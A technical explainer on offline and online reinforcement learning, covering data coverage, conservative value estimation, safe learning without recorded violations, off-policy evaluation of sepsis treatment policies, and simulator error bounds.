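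Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough *w*, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in every state in the log. The estimates for individual actions can still be too high, because the formula raises the estimate for any action that the policy takes less often than the operators did. The guarantee also covers only states in the log, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may meet other states in use. The drifting robot in the previous section was in a state outside the log.

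A newer method, described by Kim and Oh (2026) in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aims to keep the protection with less of the penalty. It bases the targets on several consecutive recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh report that this reduces excessive pessimism, and they prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. This guarantee is useful to a delivery company, because the behaviour policy is a service it already runs, but it covers safety only to the extent that the reward measures it.

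### When full coverage is still not enough

A network that generalises between similar images can learn from far less data than the formula with *S* suggests, but the result then depends on the network as well as on the log. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that good coverage is not enough in general, even when the network can represent the correct value function, a condition called realizability.

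Any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, or it falls far short of the best policy on some of these problems. With 10³⁰ possible states, which is a small number for camera images, the cube root is 10¹⁰. This requirement holds even though there are only two actions, the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner only has to choose between two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. In ordinary supervised learning, the number of examples needed to choose between two candidates would not depend on the number of states.

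The difficulty comes from covering too much. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. A log from real policies cannot contain unreachable states, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a similar result for such logs. The number of samples needed then grows either with a power of the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the planning horizon.

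Offline learning becomes feasible again under stronger assumptions, usually that updating any candidate value function gives another function the network can represent. Theorists call this "completeness", though it does not refer to how complete the data are. A larger network does not necessarily help, because adding one function to the set of candidates can violate this assumption.

These are worst cases, so they do not show that a real robot's value estimates are wrong. But they do mean that an assessor cannot infer from a coverage audit alone that the algorithm learned the right values, even if the log covers every reachable situation.

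### Why careful demonstrators leave a gap

So far we have treated a collision only as a low reward. Safe reinforcement learning usually treats it separately, as a cost with a limit. One version limits the average total cost per run. A stricter version allows no violations, so it is important to recognise states from which a violation is already unavoidable.

A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it is 0.8 metres from a wall that it can't steer around, it will hit the wall, though it hasn't yet. If an engineer grabs it first, the log ends in a state with no violation and doesn't include the collision that would have shown the danger. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states "safe-yet-infeasible" and point out that interventions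 during data collection produce them.

The standard way of learning these states shows why the missing collision matters. The algorithm gives each state a number *h*, for example −1 if it is safe and 25 if it is a violation. It then estimates the hazard of an action as

(1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × max( *h*(*s*), lowest hazard available in the next state )

If the log contains a collision, the hazard there is 25. With γ = 0.99, it is 24.74 one step earlier if every recorded action led to the collision. High values spread backwards until they reach a state where some recorded action avoided the crash. If the log contains no violations, *h* is −1 everywhere and the formula gives −1 for every state, including the one 0.8 metres from the wall, no matter how much careful driving is added.

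### How researchers obtain unsafe examples

Most offline safety research avoids this problem by using data that contain plenty of violations. The standard collection is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It has 38 simulated tasks, including driving, and more than 75,000 recorded runs. Liu and colleagues trained many policies under different limits on safety cost, pooled their runs and removed near-duplicates. The data deliberately span safe and unsafe, cautious and fast behaviour. Later studies select from DSRL to suit their own questions. *OSIL* (2026), for example, builds its main dataset from all runs that earned more than half the reward, regardless of safety cost.

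A log of careful human driving has far less spread than this. Liu and colleagues compared imitating all the data with imitating only the runs that stayed within the limit. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, imitating all the data gave an average cost of 2.30, where 1 is the limit, and imitating only the safe runs gave 0.60 with somewhat less reward. On the driving tasks, however, imitating only the safe runs still gave an average cost of 1.2. The value-learning methods gave extreme results in both directions. One had a cost of about ten times the limit on a button-pressing task but hardly moved on the driving tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating future cost. A small error in estimated reward seldom changes much, but underestimating cost near the limit can make the safety penalty disappear.

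Newer methods do considerably better on this kind of data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks. Two of them, its own and the earlier FISOR, learn the hazard values described above, and both kept the average cost within the limit on every task. Plain imitation of all the data exceeded the limit on all 26. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from ten safe runs, ten high-scoring runs and the full unlabelled dataset, met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks.

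"Within the limit" is a weaker standard here than it would be in a safety case, because the limit was 5 or 10 units of cost per run and a policy could pass while committing several violations each time. Keswani and colleagues also averaged over three separately trained policies. On one navigation task, their method's average cost was 0.65 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three policies must have been at nearly twice the limit. A company would deploy only one policy, which might be the one that exceeded the limit.

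### What happens without the unsafe examples

Xue and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to careful demonstrators. They deleted the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained six existing methods on what remained. No method met the cost limit on more than three tasks.

FISOR failed on all 17 tasks. Nine of them also appear in the study by Keswani and colleagues, where FISOR learned from data with violations and met the same limit every time. Its costs on those nine ranged from 0 to 0.97 with the unsafe data, compared with 3.2 to 28 without it. The data were prepared separately for the two studies, so the comparison isn't controlled, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

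These results are also much worse than those Liu and colleagues obtained by imitating safe runs, although the two studies used different cost limits and filtered their data differently. Liu and colleagues kept whole runs that ended well, whereas Xue and colleagues removed the violations but kept the states that lead to them. The second method produces data closer to a log in which an engineer grabs the robot just in time. Such data may be more dangerous to learn from, because the states leading up to the accident are labelled as safe.

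Xue and colleagues then supplied the missing violations without causing any. Their system, PROCO, learns from the log how the robot moves. A large language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a program that labels states as unsafe, with a margin so that near misses count too. PROCO then simulates short continuations of recorded situations, keeps the ones that end in a violation, and trains the hazard values on them. They added it to three of the methods:

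| Method | Tasks within limit, of 17 | Average cost (limit 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

These policies are much safer but earn much less reward, so some are probably safer because they attempt less. PROCO still used 100 real unsafe samples per task to check the labelling program, and safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the checks against data. On the navigation tasks, where the robot's movements are harder to predict, longer simulated continuations made the policies less safe.

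A learner therefore needs information about which situations are unsafe and what leads to them, and records of uneventful driving don't contain it. The information can come from recorded accidents, or from a written rule combined with a reasonable model of the robot's motion. A delivery company could also label every operator intervention as a warning instead of filing it as safe driving.

### Performing well and proving safety

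Completeness in EASA's sense is neither necessary nor sufficient in this theory. A log could include snow on every type of pavement but no hard braking on snow. It would look complete to an auditor who counts conditions, but its coverage coefficient would be infinite for any policy that brakes hard on snow. Conversely, a pessimistic algorithm can learn to drive well from a log with no examples of bad driving. The theory requires data on the states and actions of at least one good policy in every condition where the robot will work, in whatever proportions the developer can collect.

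That is the requirement for good average performance. A safety argument is about the policy the company deploys, and it must account for rare situations that barely affect an average. Pessimistic methods guarantee a minimum average return for the learned policy, but that minimum can still allow frequent collisions. If a trip earns 100 without a collision and 0 with one, a guaranteed average of 99 allows one collision in a hundred trips. To show at most one collision in a million trips, the developer would have to raise the minimum to 99.9999. The penalty in the roadworks example shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so reducing the gap below 100 from 1 to 0.0001 would take a hundred million times as much data. Sharper statistics for rare events can reduce that factor to about ten thousand, provided that the log contains the right situations.

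## Judging a policy from logged data before it acts

Before a learned policy controls anything, its developer will want to know how well it works, and the log may be the only evidence available. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. Gaps in the log harm this evaluation as well as training. In the kerb example, the developer can't detect the network's mistaken estimate of crossing from the same log that was inadequate for correcting it in training.

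Hospitals can't try out doses on patients just to see what happens, whereas a robotics company can at least use a closed test track. Medical researchers have therefore closely studied how to judge a policy from logged data, especially for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses remain uncertain. Many of the studies use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

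### Reweighting the recorded patients

Let π be the new policy and β the doctors' own behaviour policy. The value of π is the average return over the patient histories it would produce:

value of π = Σ *p*(*H* under π) *G*(*H*) = Σ *p*(*H* under β) × [ *p*(*H* under π) / *p*(*H* under β) ] × *G*(*H*)

where *H* is a history and *G*(*H*) its return. The second sum is an average over the histories that doctors produce, which the hospital has on record, with each return multiplied by the ratio in brackets. By the trajectory formula, both probabilities contain the same terms for how patients arrive and how their bodies respond to treatment. These terms cancel, which leaves a weight for each patient:

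*w* = ∏ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

The importance-sampling estimate is the average of *w* × *G* over all recorded patients. It requires no theory of how sepsis works. It is also unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the right answer over many datasets, but only under three conditions. First, in each state that π would encounter, doctors must sometimes have given every treatment that π would give there. Second, the evaluator must know β, but in practice has to estimate it from the records. Third, the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, because otherwise the terms for the body's response don't cancel.

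Even when all three hold, the estimate can be useless. Suppose the new policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors choose that treatment half the time at each of 20 steps. The chance that a patient's whole record matches the policy is ½ to the 20th power, or about one in a million. A database of 20,000 patients contains 0.02 matching records on average. There is a 98 percent chance that no record matches and the estimate is 0, however good the policy is. If one record does match, its weight is about a million. If that patient survived and survival scores 100, the estimate is about 5,200, even though the maximum score is 100.

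Evaluators measure this loss by the effective sample size,

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. If *m* records have equal weights and the rest have none, it equals *m*. At 90 percent agreement per step, about 2,400 of the 20,000 records would match throughout. At 50 percent agreement, patients who stayed for only four steps would match one time in sixteen. The usable records therefore come disproportionately from short stays.

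Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but introduces some bias. If only one patient's record matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied these methods to a policy for dosing fluids and vasopressors. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, and five dose levels for each drug gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so the policy could choose only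 among treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

The evaluation used a softened version of the policy that took its preferred action 99 percent of the time and split the remaining 1 percent among the other 24 actions. This gave every patient some weight. But a single treatment that differed from the policy's preferred action cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal, so the patients whose treatment most closely matched the policy still dominated the estimate.

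"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" reports training 500 versions of a treatment policy and keeping the one with the highest 95 percent lower bound on its estimated value. On 79,073 admissions from a separate database of 128 hospitals, the policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations.

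A lower bound is a sensible thing to ask for, since it should penalise a policy with little evidence behind it. One standard method, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts a margin from the estimate:

margin = *W* √( log(1/δ) / (2*N*) )

where *W* is the largest possible value of weight times return, *N* the number of patients, and δ the accepted chance of error. In the 20-step example, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 9,000. That bound is honest but says nothing.

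Komorowski and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws patients from the data with replacement and recalculates the estimate. This gives much tighter bounds but can't account for outcomes missing from the data. If 25 patients matched a policy and all of them survived, every resample would contain only survivors and the lower bound would be 100 percent survival, even though a policy that killed 11 percent of its patients would produce 25 survivors about one time in twenty. Choosing the best of 500 bounds also favours policies that scored well by chance, although testing on the separate hospital database guards against that. When Komorowski and colleagues varied their estimate of the doctors' policy, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound 66.4 percent of the time.

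### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Earlier the same year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski and Celi, had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how badly such estimates could go wrong on the same kind of data. They trained a sepsis policy on 80 percent of 19,275 patients and evaluated it on the remaining 3,855. On average, only 25 of those patients had a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

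The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted ones looked plausible, but under one, a policy of never treating anybody scored higher than both the doctors and the learned policy. Only patients whom doctors had left untreated matched that policy, and they had mostly been left untreated because they were less ill.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the simpler argument that a policy must be good if patients do best when their doses match its advice. Mortality rose with the gap between the actual doses and those their learned policy recommended, but it rose in much the same way for a random policy and for one that never treated. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to save lives. The same objection applies to the mortality pattern that Komorowski and colleagues reported,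 although their estimates of policy value do not depend on that pattern.

### Filling the gaps with a model

A model-based estimate uses the log to learn how patients respond to each treatment, then simulates the new policy on the model. Because it uses every record, the estimate varies much less between samples, but the model has to extrapolate where the log has no data. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, survival scored 100, death scored −100, and later outcomes counted for less. The doctors' 21 percent mortality corresponded to a value of about 30. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at 70, although a stay of average length with no deaths at all would be worth only about 50.

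Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much depends on the invented answers. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from MIMIC-III records with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records. By default, the benchmark treats each of the others as the average of the well-recorded treatments for that state. It can also assume that they all lead to death. The share of simulated patients who survive depends heavily on this choice:

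| Policy | Rare treatments are fatal | Rare treatments are average | Best case for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Policy trained with CQL | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the default, choosing treatments at random looks about as good as seeing a doctor. The wide range for doctors is partly an artefact of the benchmark, which discards what happened after rare treatments. A hospital can count deaths under its own doctors directly, but it has no such count for a new policy.

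Alif and colleagues propose reporting the whole range and calling one policy better only if its worst case beats the other's best case. Among comparisons where at least one policy might use a rare treatment, only 6.6 percent pass this test. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the average of common ones raises this to 46.3 percent, but the benchmark cannot confirm that assumption. The method also treats the effects of well-recorded treatments as known. When Alif and colleagues estimated these effects from samples in simulators, about one in ten passing comparisons was wrong.

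Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance weights. For a single decision, each patient contributes

*V*(*s*) + *w* × ( *G* − *Q*(*s*, *a*) )

Here *V* is the model's prediction for the new policy and *Q* is its prediction for the treatment the patient received. The second part corrects the prediction using the model's error on a real patient. For longer histories, the evaluator applies the same correction at each step, working backwards. If either the model or the weights are right, the errors cancel on average. But if no record matches the policy, *w* is zero everywhere and only the model's prediction remains. In a study by Gottesman and colleagues, a doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy did better than the doctors, but the advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling without the model.

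### Causes missing from the records

Data from more patients would narrow the statistical margins but would not add information that nobody recorded. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes one such omission. Guidelines recommend increasing vasopressors when blood pressure stays low, but doctors often stop the drugs when a dying patient moves to comfort care. The records do not label that decision, so in the data an algorithm learns from, doctors appear to withdraw treatment from very sick patients for no medical reason. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude these patients by identifying those who died soon after their vasopressors were stopped, but this method is only approximate.

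Unrecorded treatments can also change how policies compare. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III to estimate organ-failure scores under two policies, always giving intravenous fluids and never giving them. Lower scores are better. A method that ignored unrecorded treatments gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with overlapping margins of error. A method that accounted for them gave 62.1 for always and 68.6 for never, a clear advantage for giving fluids.

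Evaluators can at least estimate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. *ABC’S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, explains the E-value, which measures this strength. The guide also discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. Using data from more than 14,000 patients, OVISS projected that following its learned policy would reduce the odds of death by 19 percent (95 percent interval 9 to 27 percent). For a reduction of this size in a common outcome, the E-value is about 1.46, so an unrecorded variable associated with both the treatment and survival by a factor of 1.46 could account for the whole benefit. The attentiveness of the medical team might be such a variable.

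A related approach recalculates the policy's value under worse assumptions about how patients respond. In a sepsis simulation, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) let the true response probabilities differ from those in the data by up to a chosen factor. One estimator's median estimate of the policy's value was 0.53 with a factor of 1, which means no difference from the data, and 0.34 with a factor of 4. The evaluator still has to judge which factor is realistic.

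Developers can also lose information that the hospital did record. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering of patients from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatments. Grouping records into time steps can also obscure the order of events. If a nurse measures a patient's glucose and then raises the insulin within the same four-hour interval, the processed data may show the reading as a result of the insulin. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that such intervals reversed the apparent order of more than 70 percent of these glucose-insulin pairs in intensive-care records.

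They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual diabetes patients, where they could run the policies and see the results. Policies trained on four-hour intervals all did worse than the policy that had generated the data, but evaluation on the same processed data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Predictions from unprocessed data were reasonably accurate. The size of the error may not carry over from simulated diabetes to sepsis, but four-hour steps are standard in sepsis research. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) obtained their best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours.

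### Counting hazardous recommendations

An evaluator can answer some safety questions without estimating what would have happened if the policy had acted. For example, the evaluator can give the policy a recorded patient's data and check whether its recommendation breaks a rule.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used logged patient data to check a policy for sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and machine-learning engineers identified hazards in the treatment process. They counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive steps as hazardous, which meant jumping between no drug and the highest dose band. Among 2,160 test patients, doctors made such a change for 60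 (3 percent), while a policy based on earlier deep Q-learning research recommended one for 756 (35 percent).

Jia and colleagues then gave the network the change from the previous dose as an extra input and penalised large jumps in dose during training. The number fell to 170 patients, or 8 percent. This was still nearly three times the doctors' rate, but they judged it close enough to clinical practice to meet their requirement and used it in a safety case.

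Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the idea to the AI Clinician. Clinical experts defined four hazardous decisions. Two of them use central venous pressure, a rough indicator of how much fluid is in the circulation:

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
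| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Adequate blood pressure, fluid build-up and high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced its hazardous recommendations to 18,929, 12 percent fewer than the doctors' total.

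This improvement is modest, and some of the hazards may not be real. The patients whose low blood pressure doctors left untreated tended to have less organ failure, so the doctors may have decided that those patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some end-of-life patients remained in the data. The counts also cover only conditions that arose under the doctors' treatment, and a policy that gives a patient less fluid in the morning will face a different condition by the afternoon.

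Even so, the counts are more believable than the policy values in the same study. Those values were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival and death still scored 100 and −100, 99.5 would mean almost nobody died, and 0 would mean about half of the doctors' patients died. Actual 90-day mortality in the original MIMIC-III group was about 19 percent.

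### What to settle before a trial

A hospital can therefore use its records to learn how patients fared under existing care, where a new policy departs from that care, and how often the policy breaks clinicians' written rules. It can also estimate the value of small changes to common practice, if enough patients received the changed treatment and the records include doctors' reasons for giving it. Gottesman and colleagues recommended restricting policies to changes of this kind. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies similar reasoning in a method that balances improving outcomes against staying close to treatments that can be verified from the records.

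The records cannot establish the value of treatments that doctors never gave, and newer algorithms still face a shortage of patients whose treatment matched the policy's. In *Smart Imitator* (2025), the policy with the best estimated value had an effective sample size of 860, compared with 37,915 for the doctors. *EHR-MPC* (2026) suggests that agreement between importance sampling and a simulated patient model is stronger evidence than either alone. That is reasonable for errors that affect only one method, but if both methods use the same records, the same unrecorded causes can bias both.

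Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical data, two used a simulator, and three tested their policies in a prospective human trial. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

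An intermediate step is to run the policy on current patients without showing anyone its advice. This can expose missing measurements, laboratory results that arrive too late, and recommendations that staff consider absurd. It cannot show what the recommended treatment would have done. For the next stage, Jia and colleagues designed a workflow in which the doctor writes down a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Comparing the first and final doses shows how much the advice changes treatment. The old records cannot show this because the doctors in them had no such advice.

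## Learning by interaction, and the simulator as the source of data

Unlike a hospital, a delivery company can train its policy by interaction, usually in a simulator, which produces data about whatever the policy does. This corrects several errors that a fixed log leaves in place. The simulator, rather than the log, then has to represent the streets.

### How acting changes the data

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies online learning in rounds. In each round, the learner runs one policy, then uses all the data it has collected so far to choose the next. The usual measure of success is regret, which is the difference between the best policy's average reward and the chosen policy's, summed over all rounds.

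In the kerb example, practice corrects the overestimate quickly. With a learning rate of 0.5, one simulated collision lowers the estimate for crossing from 12 to −44, below the 10 for waiting. Compounding error also shrinks, because images of the grass enter the data when the robot drifts onto it. When the current policy is compared with its own fresh data, the coverage coefficient is 1, apart from sampling error.

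Underestimates are harder to correct. If the network values a safe crossing at 5 when it is worth 12, the robot keeps waiting and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Algorithms therefore explore, either through occasional random actions or through optimism. GOLF, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues analyse, keeps every candidate value function that fits the data so far and follows the one with the highest predicted return. Either the robot does as well as predicted, or the new data contradict the prediction and the algorithm discards that candidate. This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism that works for a fixed log, and it makes sense only where mistakes are tolerable.

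### Coverability and the states that exploration misses

Some environments need far more exploration than others. Xie and colleagues measure this with coverability, the lowest coverage coefficient that any dataset could achieve if it had to cover every candidate policy. They prove that it equals

*C* = Σ (highest probability with which any policy reaches *s* and takes *a*)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs at one time step, and the step is the one with the largest sum. On the route with twenty left-or-right choices, some policy reaches each end point with certainty, so the sum is about a million. If the streets rejoin so that the robot can only ever be at one of 50 corners, with two choices at each, the sum is at most 100. Camera images don't raise it, even though no two are alike, as long as each image identifies the underlying situation. Nor do things that change regardless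 of the robot's actions, such as clouds.

After *N* runs, GOLF's average shortfall is at most about

*H* √( *C* log|*F*| / *N* )

leaving out constants and smaller logarithms. Here *H* is the number of steps in a run, |*F*| is the number of candidate value functions, and a run earns at most 1 in total. The learner needs no earlier dataset and doesn't need to know what a good one would contain. The theorem does keep an assumption from the offline theory, that updating any candidate value function gives another candidate. With *H* = 100, *C* = 100 and log|*F*| = 10, the bound falls to 0.01 only after 10¹¹ runs. Practical algorithms manage with less, though they still need millions of steps on hard tasks.

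A dataset that covers one good policy can be enough for offline learning, but Xie and colleagues prove that the existence of such a dataset does not make online learning efficient. Suppose only one of the million end points earns a reward. A learner with a log from an operator who knew the way can copy the route, whereas a learner without the log tries about half a million routes on average. This is a good reason to begin with imitation, as the 2025 sidewalk system did.

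Their proof also shows only that unexplored states and actions contribute little to the average, not that the learner explores them all. Suppose a cyclist swerves onto the pavement once in 100,000 simulated trips, whatever the robot does. After 50,000 trips there is a 61 percent chance that the robot has never met one, and more varied steering won't make an encounter more likely. Because the encounter is rare whatever the robot does, it also adds almost nothing to *C*. The guarantee can therefore hold in full for a policy that has never practised the manoeuvre the encounter requires. Developers can make such encounters more common by deliberately varying the simulator, or through self-play, in which copies of the policy control the other road users.

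### Learning on the real system

A robot that needs millions of steps to learn would have accidents on real streets, and some of them would be irreversible. Conventional algorithms assume that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but a robot destroyed in a collision cannot return to an earlier state.

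Constrained learning reduces the harm by an amount that depends on how the limit is defined. The most popular version limits the average cost per run, which still permits many collisions. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy may collide on one trip in a hundred, which allows 1,000 collisions over 100,000 training trips even if every policy used during training meets the limit. A second version limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest version requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with certainty, and researchers use it when they want safety during learning as well as afterwards.

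To meet the strictest version from the first trip, the learner needs information it hasn't gathered, such as the fact that rolling off a kerb is dangerous. One way to supply this is a shield, a separate program that blocks any action that would break a written rule. A shield that keeps the robot a metre from pedestrians depends on the robot's ability to detect them. Because the shield blocks dangerous actions, the training data may also lack examples of them, as logs from careful demonstrators do.

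### What the simulator has to represent

During simulated training, the policy supplies the actions, and the simulator supplies everything else in the trajectory formula. The simulator's starting conditions determine which streets, weather and crowds the robot meets. Its dynamics determine how the robot moves, including how far it slides on ice. It must also generate the camera images and the reactions of pedestrians and drivers.

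Only the simulator's starting conditions resemble an ordinary dataset. An assessor can count how many simulated trips begin in snow and compare the count with weather records. The simulator's models of dynamics, sensors and other people are rules about what follows an action, so counting doesn't test them. These rules have to be right for the actions the policy might take, including ones that no human driver has taken.

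A simulator can easily give an agent better sensor data than it will have in operation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical live trial, describes an agent that trains on clean, complete data about every aircraft, then is frozen and has to work from radar feeds that may be noisy, late or missing. A simulator can also get timing wrong. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing delays as a separate category, alongside physical and sensing errors, and warns that the best policy in simulation may not be the best on the track.

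### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma limits the difference between a policy's return in a simulator and its return in the real world. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

difference ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

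for rewards between 0 and 1. Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any state. The transition error, ε_T, is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured as an L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Suppose the simulator never lets the robot break down, while a real robot has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking down at each step. The simulator gives 0.005 too much probability to carrying on and 0.005 too little to breaking down, so the distance is 0.01.

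If the rewards are exactly right, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01, the bound is

0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5

The highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the simulator's prediction could be wrong by almost half of that. An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 1 to the prediction error.

Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma exaggerates, because it counts the same lost probability more than once. Their own bound is

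1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which gives 33.1 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, and the breakdown example shows why. If the robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down and nothing afterwards, the simulator predicts a return of 100 and the real robot averages 66.9. An engineer who compared single steps would find that the simulator agreed with reality 995 times in a thousand.

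A policy selected by training in the simulator can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, or about 66, because the simulator might overestimate the selected policy's performance and underestimate the best policy's.

A simulator with an error of 0.01 won't necessarily be wrong by 33 points, because errors can cancel out or affect only situations where nothing is at stake. A developer normally can't calculate the bound for a real product, because ε_T is the largest error in any state, including states that nobody has measured. With γ = 0.999, the original lemma gives a bound of 4,995 on a scale of 1,000, which is uninformative. Checking accuracy on ordinary steps can't rule out a large error in the return, and leaving out one lasting failure can cause more error than many small inaccuracies.

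### How developers test a simulator

Developers usually compare simulated behaviour with recordings, but deciding how closely the two must match is harder. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with the simulator described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, which is for training AI agents to direct aircraft. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights and runs up to 200 times faster than real time.

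Pepper and colleagues compared the time descending Boeing 737-800s took to reach the bottom of the descent in simulated flights and in held-out recordings. The two cumulative distributions differed by up to 15.8 percentage points, and matching them would require shifting flights by an average of 31.8 seconds. They acknowledge that such distances are difficult to interpret. When they predicted a week of real traffic, the error in the rate of descent averaged 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for the standard industry model. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't establish that the error is small enough.

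In another test, Pepper and colleagues replayed 31 exercises from a course for trainee controllers, issuing the same instructions at the same times, and measured how far each aircraft was from its original position. Instructors suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors were well below both limits in every exercise. However, the original positions came from the training college's own simulator, so the test shows that the exercises were copied faithfully but provides little evidence about real flight. They leave radio failures and other rare events to future work.

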